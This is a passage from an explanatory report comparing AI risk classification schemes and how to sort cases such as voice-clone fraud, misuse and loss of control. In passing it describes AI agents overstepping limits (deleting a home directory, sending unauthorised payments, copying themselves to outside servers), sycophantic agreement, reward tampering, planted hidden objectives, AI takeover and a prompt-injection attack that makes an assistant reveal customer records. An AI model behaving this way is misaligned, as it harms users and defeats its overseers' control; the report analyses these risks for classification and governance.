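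| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, and outputs that are too alike | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment, or unwarranted aversion to AI | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including mass disinformation | Misuse |
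| Information security | Easier hacking and phishing, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse images and sexual images of adults made without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data or parts from other suppliers that nobody can trace | Technical |

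NIST labels each of its twelve risks by its outcome, its object or its source. "Data privacy", for example, names the thing at risk, while "confabulation" names the behaviour that creates the risk. This mix does no harm in a checklist, where a company can work through all twelve. But it makes cases harder to count, because a false answer that damages a person's reputation could go under confabulation or information integrity.

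Regrouping the list by cause doesn't remove the difficulty. Data privacy ends up in all three groups, since a model can leak data by itself, a criminal can extract it, and the practice of collecting it can affect everyone. More surprisingly, human-AI configuration goes under misuse by humans, even though a lonely man who becomes attached to a chatbot is hardly misusing it the way a hacker does.

NIST considered only risks that already had evidence behind them, and excluded speculative risks from more advanced systems. This is stricter than DeepMind's approach, which included such risks if they seemed near enough and marked them as anticipated. None of NIST's twelve risks corresponds to MIT's 7.1, so an organization that uses only NIST's list has no heading for a system that pursues its own goals.

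NIST promised in the 2024 document to revise it in light of new evidence, but had not replaced it by June 2026. At that time, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still listed the July 2024 edition and described the parent framework, from January 2023, as under revision. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a separate profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

### Tangible and intangible harm

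The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the parts that any account of harm needs and leaves the detailed categories to the people using it. CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) explains that the framework defines these parts and how they relate "without imposing a single interpretation of AI harm".

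CSET defines AI harm as occurring when an entity experiences harm, or potential harm, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The entity can be a person, but CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* also mentions the environment, property, infrastructure and social structure.

The word "directly" makes this definition narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, which includes harm that AI causes indirectly. If publishers stop hiring junior writers because AI produces the first drafts, sorters could disagree about whether the link is direct. The definition is wider in another respect, because it counts potential harm, which the OECD would call a hazard.

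The framework then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as the francs missing from the Schwyz company's account. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, or has no material or physical effect. For example, the business partner whose voice the criminals cloned might feel violated.

The distinction between tangible and intangible harm helps with evidence, since a bank statement can show whether money has gone but not how humiliated someone feels. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out, with reference to CSET's work, that the distinction is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a chatbot deepens a user's depression until he loses his job. The depression is intangible at first, but a doctor can diagnose it, and the lost wages are tangible. It would be sensible to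 record both harms.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* shows how to customise the framework with an example that lists tangible and intangible harm types separately for an incident database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* bases ten harm categories on CSET's and adds three: psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

### A list built from complaints

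Experts wrote all these lists, and they could have missed things that users notice. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to build a scheme from complaints on Reddit. The team, based at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 across 1,000 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

Google's language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite first picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and summarised each in two or three sentences. From the summaries it extracted 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, it assigned each post to every category that clearly fitted. The computing cost about $3,500.

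The 12 categories are:

- inaccurate output;
- bias and discrimination;
- autonomous agents and devices;
- cybersecurity;
- financial harm;
- intellectual property;
- misleading content;
- platform governance, such as wrongful account bans;
- privacy;
- psychological distress;
- technical glitches;
- user frustration.

Two researchers checked samples at each stage. In a sample of 100 posts, the first filter classified 84% correctly. Of the 50 posts it selected, 70% were about harm from AI. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in it. Rowe and colleagues accepted some irrelevant posts to miss as few relevant ones as possible, and relied on the final step to remove them. But only about 22,000 posts ended up under "other", so many irrelevant posts probably remain in the counts.

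The filter found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample, but that overstates how well it did on the full collection. The sample contained equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, while the full collection has nine rejected posts for every selected one. Judging by the published figures, one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample should have been kept. At that rate, the filter found only about 80% of the relevant posts in the full collection and missed about 100,000. This estimate rests on a single error, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

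The summaries were better: the researchers judged 93% of them factual and 96% complete, again from a sample of 100. For the final assignment to categories, they checked 129 labels on 60 posts and accepted 89%. This shows that the labels were mostly reasonable, but it gives little information about labels the model missed.

The two researchers, who had both worked on the scheme, initially agreed on 71.7% of these posts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Rowe and colleagues note that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem, was 0.645.

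The hierarchy is also suspiciously regular. The instructions allowed two to eight subnodes per category, yet 11 of the 12 categories have exactly four and the other has three. This pattern probably comes from the model, not the complaints. Rowe and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to spot emerging concerns and do not claim it is definitive.

To see what it contained, the researchers compared it with MIT's 24 subdomains:

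- **Covered (13):** everything in domains 1 to 3, together with 4.1, 4.3, 5.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 7.3.
- **Partly covered (8):** cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), loss of human agency (5.2), competitive dynamics (6.4), governance failure (6.5), AI pursuing its own goals (7.1), dangerous capabilities (7.2), lack of transparency (7.4) and multi-agent risks (7.6).
- **Missed (3):** power centralization (6.1), environmental harm (6.6), and AI welfare and rights (7.5).

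Some of the partial matches are loose. The only Reddit subnode matched to competitive dynamics, MIT's heading for an AI race, is about misleading claims from vendors. The match for 7.1 covers models that ignore instructions and agents that take actions nobody asked for, such as one that deleted a user's entire home directory, but these behaviors are far from seeking power.

One would expect this pattern from personal complaints. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting, and an individual can rarely connect a power station's emissions to a particular chatbot. Some posts did cover the missed subjects, but too few to form a subnode. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

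But the complaints also included harms that MIT's list describes only in general terms or not at all. About 34,000 posts concerned how algorithms treat gig workers, including pay that drivers found deceptive or unpredictable. Another 8,500 were about grief over a discontinued or altered AI companion. Posts about this grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. MIT's 5.1 covers emotional dependence on AI, but these users suffered when a company took the product away.

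The Reddit scheme also divides privacy into four subnodes: exposed personal information, leaked business secrets, data used for training without consent, and surveillance. Rowe and colleagues criticise MIT for treating privacy as a single category. This is a little unfair, because MIT puts malicious surveillance under 4.1, but the separate subnode for training data is useful. Someone who objects to a company training on her emails has a grievance even if the model never leaks any of them.

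User frustration was by far the largest category, with 45% of the posts, followed by inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Cybersecurity had about 2%. Like the entry counts in the MIT repository, these shares do not rank the harms by danger. Malware is more dangerous than slow software, although it falls in a much smaller category.

### How ethics and safety research divide the ground

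Researchers have blind spots too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The study's high-level categories draw partly on the DeepMind list, which Kasirzadeh had also worked on.

The pair drew up a separate list of risks for each field, with 60 specific categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories based only on its title and abstract.

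In general, the ethics papers concentrated on injustice and harms that people already suffer, and the safety papers on what capable systems might do later. The ethics papers were nearly alone in covering unequal environmental damage, algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. The safety papers were nearly alone in covering systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, tampering with the reward signals that train a system, and models whose stated reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

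The fields also share subjects, but they usually worry about different aspects of them.

| Shared subject | Concern in ethics papers | Concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | People get no explanation of a decision, or one they cannot act on | Developers cannot monitor or control what happens inside a model |
| Training data | Use of intellectual property, and illegal or abusive material | What the model memorises and which abilities it gains |
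| Conditions that change after training | The system becomes unfair to some groups | The system performs worse |
| Models that anyone can download | Who is accountable for harm | How people could misuse them |

Someone who sorts risks with only one field's list of harms will see only part of many problems. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic system began to fail after the local population changed, a safety researcher might record a drop in accuracy, while an ethics researcher might ask whether the errors fell mainly on recent immigrants.

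Some of the division comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. The ethics papers all came from two conferences, while the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Work that belongs to both fields but appeared elsewhere could easily be missing.

They also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It placed 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement". The label does not imply hostility, since it includes papers that cite the other field in passing, and a paper on a narrow technical fault has little reason to discuss fairness. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

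The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. Their kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Harm-based schemes suit the ethics papers better because those papers usually start from somebody who has suffered a harm, so the sorter can ask what that person lost. If a model copies itself to an outside server and does nothing else, nobody has yet lost money, health or privacy. MIT can classify that event only because its domain 7 covers faults in the system as well as damage to people.

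### One cause in many boxes

Sorting by harm works well when the evidence begins with a complaint. A delivery driver whose pay suddenly drops can report the loss without knowing whether a bug, a new pricing rule or a manager's decision caused it. Sorting this way also keeps attention on the people harmed. An investigator who files a problem under "unequal performance across groups" has reason to ask which groups are affected, while one who files it under "technical failure" might stop at an average error rate that looks acceptable.

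Sorting by the kind of harm is less useful for preventing future harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that effective prevention requires a better understanding of how the use of AI leads to harm in practice. A list of harms does not explain how they came about, and it can hide that several of them have the same source.

Sorting by harm can separate problems that share a cause, such as training data. According to Weidinger and colleagues, discrimination and toxic language stem largely from training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some groups, and privacy leaks stem from private information in the same text. MIT's scheme would scatter these harms across subdomains 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.1. A company with a different team for each subdomain might treat one large problem as four small ones.

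But tracing a harm to its source doesn't always identify the best remedy. To keep a model from revealing private details, for example, a developer can remove them from the training data, use training methods that make individual records harder to recover, or restrict who may use the model. Weidinger and colleagues recommend considering such measures together.

They also warn that a remedy for one harm can make another worse. For example, measures against toxic language can reduce a model's performance for some social groups. The company would then see fewer complaints under 1.2 and more under 1.3, and if it looked at each category separately, it might not realise that the same measures had caused both changes.

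## Choosing a scheme for the purpose at hand

No scheme suits every purpose. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans, write up consultations and answer patients' questions, and its staff have started to report problems. Before the hospital borrows a scheme or designs its own, it has five things to settle:

1. what the classification is for, and who will use it;
2. what counts as one item: a risk, an incident or something a model can do;
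3. which question divides the categories;
4. whether an item can have several labels or only one;
5. what to do with items that fit nowhere.

### From purpose to categories

The purpose comes first because most of the other answers depend on it. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, illustrate this with computers. Buyers who want processing power need categories based on things like processors and memory, while those who care more about everyday use need categories based on the interface and how many programs can run at once. Neither classification is the correct one, and Nickerson and colleagues doubt that anyone could define a "best" classification, so they aim for a useful one.

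Similarly, the hospital should sort its reports by what went wrong if it wants to stop problems recurring, and by the harm to patients if it has to decide whom to compensate. Shah and colleagues were grouping dangers by remedy, so they asked questions such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, and avoided subject headings such as cyberattacks. A distinction is worth making only if it could change what somebody does. If the hospital would handle a misread scan and a wrong answer from its chatbot the same way, it gains little by separating them.

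People often find the right question only after they have begun to sort. Nickerson and colleagues say this has happened to them, and their method allows for it. In each round, the sorter can either look for what real examples have in common or start from general ideas and test them on examples. The work ends when a round changes no categories and every category contains at least one item, among other conditions.

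That rule about empty categories would remove AI takeover from a scheme for incidents but not from one for possible risks, so the choice of unit matters. The ability to imitate a voice from a recording is a capability, its use against accounts departments is a risk, and the Schwyz fraud is an incident. A list that mixes all three can include the same danger three times. Even a list of incidents needs a rule for what counts as one, because a scammer ringing forty companies with the same cloned voice could be one incident or forty.

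Single labels suit decisions that need one answer, such as which department investigates a report, but they require a rule for cases that fit two categories. For example, the hospital might send any leak of patient data to the privacy officer, whatever else went wrong. Giving each report several labels preserves more information, but the percentages of reports in each category can then add up to more than 100, so the hospital can't use them to divide its safety budget. Slattery and colleagues combine the approaches by giving each risk exactly one answer to each of their causal questions while allowing their seven domains to overlap.

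Entries that can't be classified need to be separated by reason, because putting them all under "other" would hide signs that the scheme needs a new category. When Slattery and colleagues coded risks by cause, 136 entries did not contain enough information. Another 87 did not fit their definition of a risk, such as one that read "Governance - Regulation" and never explained how regulation was a danger. Neither kind is a reason to change the categories. But several similar reports that are clear and relevant and still fit no category suggest that the scheme needs a new one.

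### Why the criteria conflict

Nickerson and colleagues define "taxonomy" more strictly than most people do. Their definition requires one or more dimensions, each of which works like a question with at least two possible answers. The answers must cover every case without overlapping, so each item gets exactly one answer per question. The number of possible combinations is the number of answers to each question multiplied together. The MIT causal taxonomy has three questions with three answers each, so it has 27 combinations.

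A taxonomy can meet this definition and still be useless, so they add five qualities:

- Concise: people can understand and apply it. One possible yardstick is between five and nine dimensions.
- Robust: it has enough categories to separate items that differ in ways that matter.
- Comprehensive: it has a place for every known item.
- Extendible: people can add categories when new kinds of item appear.
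- Explanatory: knowing where an item belongs tells people something useful about it.

Nickerson and colleagues regard all five conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient test they offer is whether other people use the taxonomy, and they admit this is circular.

They also point out that robustness can conflict with conciseness. The hospital would soon run into this conflict and others. Suppose it starts with two categories, deliberate harm and everything else. These are easy to remember, don't overlap, and cover every case. But almost every report will go under "everything else", so the hospital will learn very little.

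The hospital might then split the second category into three: the system gave a wrong output, staff relied on an output without checking it, or patient data leaked. These categories are more informative, but they overlap. If a doctor prescribes a wrong dose because the system suggested it, the incident belongs in the first two. The hospital could count such incidents only as wrong outputs, but its figures would then understate how often staff fail to check. It could also create a category for every combination of faults, which would remove the overlap, but three faults produce seven categories and six produce 63.

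The definition that Nickerson and colleagues use suggests a better solution, which is to ask separately whether the output was wrong, whether someone relied on it without checking, and whether data leaked. Each question is answered yes or no, so the answers cannot overlap, and the form stays short. In practice this is the same as allowing several labels, so the hospital gives up a single list of categories whose shares add up to 100%.

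Revising a scheme also makes older records harder to compare with newer ones. If the hospital adds a category in June for AI agents that act without permission, its records will show no such incidents before June and perhaps a dozen after. To find out whether the problem is growing, someone would have to reclassify the earlier reports.

Published schemes make similar compromises. Slattery and colleagues observed that many of the schemes they collected cover a wide range of risks but have overlapping categories, while others are short because they leave risks out. Few describe how they would be revised.

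### Six threats in four schemes

The table shows where six threats would go in four schemes: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, the four DeepMind areas from Shah and colleagues, the MIT domains from Slattery and colleagues, and NIST's generative AI profile. The placements are this report's own, based on the published headings and definitions, and other readers could reasonably disagree about some of them.

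| Threat | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice to obtain a payment | Malicious use (criminal activity) | Misuse | 4.3 fraud and scams | Information integrity or information security |
| A chatbot gives a wrong medical answer and the patient follows it | Malfunctions (reliability) | Mistakes or misalignment | 3.1 false information, 5.1 overreliance or 7.3 lack of capability | Confabulation and human-AI configuration |
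| A chatbot reveals a stranger's address from its training data | Outside the scope | Misalignment, or misuse if someone extracted it to cause harm | 2.1 compromise of privacy | Data privacy |
| An agent sends a payment that it was only supposed to prepare | Malfunctions (reliability or loss of control) | Misalignment or mistakes | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals or 7.3 lack of capability | No clear heading |
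| Publishers stop hiring junior writers | Systemic risks (labour market) | Structural risks | 6.2 inequality and worse jobs or 6.3 devaluation of human effort | No heading |
| An AI system takes lasting power over people | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Misalignment | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | No heading |

The wrong medical answer changes category the most from scheme to scheme. Bengio and colleagues class it as a reliability problem. Under the MIT scheme, its category can depend on whether the sorter focuses on the false statement, the patient's trust or the system's weakness. Under the DeepMind areas, it depends on why the chatbot was wrong. If the patient never mentioned his heart condition, the chatbot lacked a fact about the outside world, and the error counts as a mistake. But the chatbot might have called the pain harmless because he had said he was sure it was nothing, and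 Shah and colleagues class this tendency to agree with people as misalignment. In one experiment they cite, users told a model whether they liked an argument before it gave its opinion, and its verdict matched theirs 80% of the time. The patient's medical record would look the same in both cases, so a doctor reviewing it could use the MIT scheme but probably not the DeepMind areas.

Voice-clone fraud is easy to classify in every scheme except NIST's, which has no heading for fraud. A company using NIST's scheme could file it under information integrity, as false content, or under information security, as a form of phishing. Anyone counting frauds would have to search both headings and separate the frauds from many other entries.

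The report by Bengio and colleagues puts an AI takeover and a wrong medical answer under the same main category, malfunctions. Readers can infer from the category that neither depends on a malicious user, but almost nothing about how severe the harm would be or who could prevent it. A ministry that reported only the number of "malfunctions" would add chatbot errors to possible catastrophes. To count them separately, it would have to use the report's subheadings, which distinguish reliability from loss of control.

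### Scope is a choice

The table also has gaps, but a missing threat is not necessarily unimportant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no category for leaked personal data, for example, but the first edition, from January 2025, covered privacy, along with bias, environmental impacts and copyright. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as those "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities".

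In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change, which followed extensive consultation. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so rigorous analysis can be especially valuable there. A narrower report also complements other work, particularly that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report also refers to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit that led to the series. The declaration stressed dangers at the frontier, including misuse, control problems and cybersecurity, but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

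The first reason justifies a separate report on frontier risks, but it doesn't show that the other risks deserve less attention. The second reason is a division of labour, which works only if somebody else covers the risks the report has dropped. A government that relied on this report alone would learn about cyberattacks and job losses but not about biased decisions or leaked records.

The location of the frontier is also debatable. The "emerging" risks include some that, according to Bengio and colleagues, have already caused documented harm. The report still covers scams that use AI-generated content, although criminals were cloning voices by 2019 with much weaker technology. It also still covers sexual images made without the subject's consent, but as a form of criminal activity, even though many victims would call them an invasion of privacy. So the report dropped privacy as a topic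 but kept some of the harms to privacy under another name.

A change of scope can mislead people who compare editions. Someone who built a list of national priorities from the report's headings in 2025 and again in 2026 would see privacy disappear and might conclude that leaks had become rarer. The report doesn't claim this, and a footnote states that the new scope is narrower and names the four topics.

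Other schemes limit what they cover for reasons of method. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to do significant damage to humanity. They say other risks are important too, but argue that severe harm needs a different approach from most others because developers cannot wait to see it happen before deciding how to prevent it. Slattery and colleagues leave single-industry frameworks out of their repository, and suggest that one of these might better serve someone with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnosis. The hospital should probably take this advice, and write down what its own scheme excludes and who handles the excluded cases.

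### Seven labels instead of one box

Instead of asking which box a risk belongs in, a sorter can describe it from several sides. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each gets a label on seven dimensions:

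- Intent: whether the harm is intentional or unintentional.
- Competency: whether a model succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, from AI or from both together.
- Polarity: whether it involves a single agent or interactions among several.
- Linearity: whether one step leads directly to the next, or the causes include feedback loops and cascades.
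- Reach: whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity or spreads to third parties.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political unrest.

This is close to what Nickerson and colleagues mean by a taxonomy, and an ordinary list of categories is the special case with only one dimension.

The extra labels are most useful for loss of control, which has a single heading in the report by Bengio and colleagues. Chin describes sudden loss of control as one capable AI system causing a catastrophe through a direct chain of events. Gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback loops, as people hand more and more of the economy to AI.

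Chin also links labels to possible remedies. Intentional harm calls for measures such as checking customers' identities and protecting models from theft, while unintentional harm calls for clearer accountability and investigation of what failed. Harm involving many agents calls for mapping how they interact. Chin offers no remedies specific to the labels for a single agent, for harm that stays with those involved, or for direct effects.

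The labels also don't always separate risks that differ in obvious ways. Attacks with weapons and attacks with computers differ on only one of the seven dimensions. Humans carry out the first, while either humans or AI systems might carry out the second. Chin was not trying to classify fraud, but the Schwyz fraud would arguably have the same seven labels as an attack with a biological weapon. Both are intentional and use a model that works well, and in both a person causes direct harm by a simple route. None of the dimensions records how likely or how severe the harm is, and Chin lists the absence of both estimates as a limitation.

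For this reason Chin also draws a separate pathway for each danger, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing organisms, an attacker uses it to make and spread a pathogen, and a pandemic follows. People could intervene early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by preparing for pandemics. For gradual loss of control, early intervention is harder because the hazard is capable AI, which most people want. Chin therefore expects most of the work to come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs. The pathways are more useful for planning than the labels, but each describes only one scenario.

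The main drawback of labelling risks on several dimensions is the number of judgements required. Six risks on seven dimensions require 42 labels, and nine of these are "variable" in Chin's summary table. Chin introduces this label for dimensions that are not specifically relevant to a risk, but also uses it when either answer is possible, as when a cyberattack could come from humans or AI systems. Gradual loss of control is "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table, but "variable" on both dimensions in the detailed discussion. If one author's labels can differ within a paper, two people working separately will probably differ more often.

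Some of the labels are hard to accept even where the paper is consistent. Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a risk whose harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, but nearly everyone killed in a deliberate pandemic would be a third party. Perhaps Chin meant that attackers choose their victims, whereas pollution harms people by accident, but the definition of reach does not include this distinction.

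The difficulties grow quickly when there are many items to sort. Even without "variable", the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations. If the hospital collected 500 reports, it would have to assign 3,500 labels, and each combination would contain fewer than three reports on average. If two sorters agreed on 90% of the labels for each dimension, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all seven labels for slightly less than half of the reports.

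The hospital would do better to keep two or three dimensions that affect what it does, such as whether anyone meant harm and whether the system failed or worked as designed. Chin's full set of seven makes more sense for a government team that spends months on a handful of severe risks. That team has time to debate each label and record its reasons, and it can add likelihood and severity, which the seven dimensions leave out.

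## Deciding what counts as misuse, from fraud to weapons

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Under this definition, a person must intend harm and use AI to cause it, so accidents and incompetence don't count. Intent is easy to judge in most scams, but not in every case.

### Intending the harm

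Harm is part of a fraudster's plan even if he only wants the money, because he can't get it unless the victim loses it. This suggests asking, in doubtful cases, whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. The voice-cloning scam in Schwyz would have earned nothing without the company's loss. A driver who speeds to get home early would still get home if he hit nobody, so he is reckless but does not intend to injure anyone.

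Blackmail meets the test just as clearly, because the threat works only if the victim fears the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who create fake intimate pictures of someone and threaten to release them unless the victim pays.

Intent is harder to judge when someone makes an intimate image but doesn't use it for blackmail. A student who runs a classmate's photo through a "nudify" app may call it a joke and expect her never to find out. His plan doesn't depend on upsetting her, but he plainly intends to make a sexual image of someone who hasn't agreed to it, and most people would say that this is the harm. Anyone classifying the case therefore has to decide what the harm is before asking whether it was intended.

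Anderljung and Hazell admit that what counts as misuse depends on values, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. But a government that uses facial recognition to persecute a minority, one of their examples, would probably still defend this as a public safety measure.

### What the fraud figures measure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of losses, the $893 million mentioned earlier. "AI-related" is a descriptor, an extra label for complaints that also have a crime type. An investment scam with a fake video of a celebrity would count under both, so adding the AI figure to the figures for crime types would count the same losses twice.

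iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a breakdown of the AI-related losses, which the table compares with the FBI's totals.

| Type of scam | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise, including cloned executives' voices | Over $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1% |
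| Romance and confidence | Over $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice | Over $5 million | No separate total | Unknown |

Frauds like the one in Schwyz belong in the second row. That row and the distress calls together account for only about 4% of AI-related losses, although cloned voices may also be used in other scams.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams make up about 70% of the AI-related losses and are expensive with or without AI, at roughly $118,500 per complaint, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles a criminal's takings. INTERPOL (2026) claims that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but does not explain in its announcement how it measured profit or whether it compared frauds of the same kind.

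The FBI's count depends on victims mentioning AI, and many can't tell that a criminal used it. The bureau warns that its figures may be too low. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. This is probably not independent evidence, because the federation builds on the FBI's data. Its estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency crime are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied one multiplier throughout. That assumes victims of AI fraud fail to report it as often as other victims do.

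Bengio and colleagues caution that there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and many victims are too embarrassed to report. AI companies publish their own reports on criminals who abuse their models, but they can't observe someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. The FBI had not published AI figures before, so there is no earlier year for comparison. AI-enabled fraud clearly costs victims a great deal, but these sources can't show how much of it would have happened without AI.

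Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. A survey can count victims who never went to the police, but not those who haven't yet discovered the images.

### Reckless users and companies that know

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to collect overdue rent and never reads the messages it sends. The agent threatens a tenant who has already paid. This is not misuse, because the landlord's plan would have worked without the false threat, so he did not intend it. Someone classifying the case would choose technical failure, because the agent got the facts wrong, or overreliance, because the landlord trusted the agent without checking its messages.

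The answer can change if expecting harm counts as intending it, as it does on a literal reading of the MIT causal taxonomy. At first the landlord expected nothing in particular. If two more tenants complain and he leaves the agent running, he knows it will probably make another threat, and that threat is intentional in the MIT sense. The DeepMind definition of misuse can be read either way, because it doesn't specify whether the user has to intend the harm or only the instruction that leads to it.

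The same question arises for companies. Suppose a company learns that some customers use its image generator to make fake nude images of their classmates, and it keeps selling the product unchanged. Those customers are misusing AI. On the narrower reading, the company has not committed misuse, because it could still sell the product to everyone else. Critch and Russell would call its conduct "willful indifference." If expecting the harm is enough, the company belongs in the same category as the customers. The maker of an app whose only function is to create such images intends the harm on either reading, because its sales depend on that harm.

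Companion chatbots are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies which found that products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence. By the check above, a company intends this harm if its profits come mainly from dependent users, because it needs their dependence, but not if most of its income comes from people who chat for ten minutes a day. An investigator would need the company's sales data to tell which is the case.

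It seems best to reserve "misuse" for harm that someone's plan requires, and to record separately what each party knew. A criminal who loses one tool will look for another, while a company might change its product after a fine.

### Attacks on AI systems

The intent behind a criminal attack on an AI system is usually obvious, but the attacker may not use AI. For example, thieves could copy a company's unreleased model without using any AI themselves. That would be theft of a trade secret and a crime against the model's owner, but not misuse of AI. The MIT scheme covers it under 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks.

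In other attacks, the AI system is both the target and the means. Someone might plant misleading instructions in a document so that a company's AI assistant reads them and reveals customer records. The attacker intends the harm and uses the assistant to cause it, so the attack passes the test for misuse. Someone classifying it under the MIT scheme would still probably choose 2.2, because the attack exploits a weakness in the assistant. Bengio and colleagues cover such attacks in their chapter on cyberattacks, under malicious use.

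Tampering could lead investigators to mistake misuse for misalignment. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as interference with an AI system's development that changes its behaviour once it is in use. For example, a saboteur might give a model a hidden objective. Its developer would see the model pursuing ends that nobody at the company wanted, and would naturally suspect misalignment. To classify the case as misuse, the developer would need evidence that a person had planted the objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but it is still uncertain how feasible tampering is in practice, and experts disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it.

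### When AI does most of the work

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its models. Bengio and colleagues, who describe the case without naming the company, report that the attackers automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

This is misuse because people wanted the intrusion and used AI to achieve it. The percentage doesn't change that. It is also the company's own estimate, and because it measures effort, it is weak evidence of who made the important choices. The MIT question about the responsible entity is harder to answer. People made the main decisions and AI took most of the actions, so "Other" may be the most accurate code.

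Misuse is harder to identify when people give an AI agent less specific instructions. INTERPOL warns that agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". A criminal who orders an agent to defraud pensioners intends the harm, even if he takes no further part. But someone might ask an agent only to make money, and the agent might turn to fraud without further instructions. If its owner had no reason to expect this, the fraud is misalignment. If he had seen the agent commit fraud before and restarted it anyway, the label depends on whether expecting fraud counts as intending it.

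A single operation can also need two labels. If an agent sent to spy then disabled a hospital's computers without being asked, the spying would still be misuse, but the damage to the hospital would be classified separately as misalignment or possibly loss of control.

### Dividing misuse by perpetrator, victim and scale

Misuse is such a broad category that most schemes divide it further. Anderljung and Hazell's examples involve different perpetrators, including scammers, propagandists, armed groups and authoritarian governments. Dividing misuse by perpetrator makes it easier to choose a remedy. An AI company can check its customers against a list of known scammers, but this won't stop a government that builds its own surveillance system. Restricting exports of AI chips might slow that government. However, the perpetrator is often unknown, which limits the usefulness of this division. Bengio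 and colleagues list the difficulty of tracing AI-generated content to its creators among the main challenges for policymakers.

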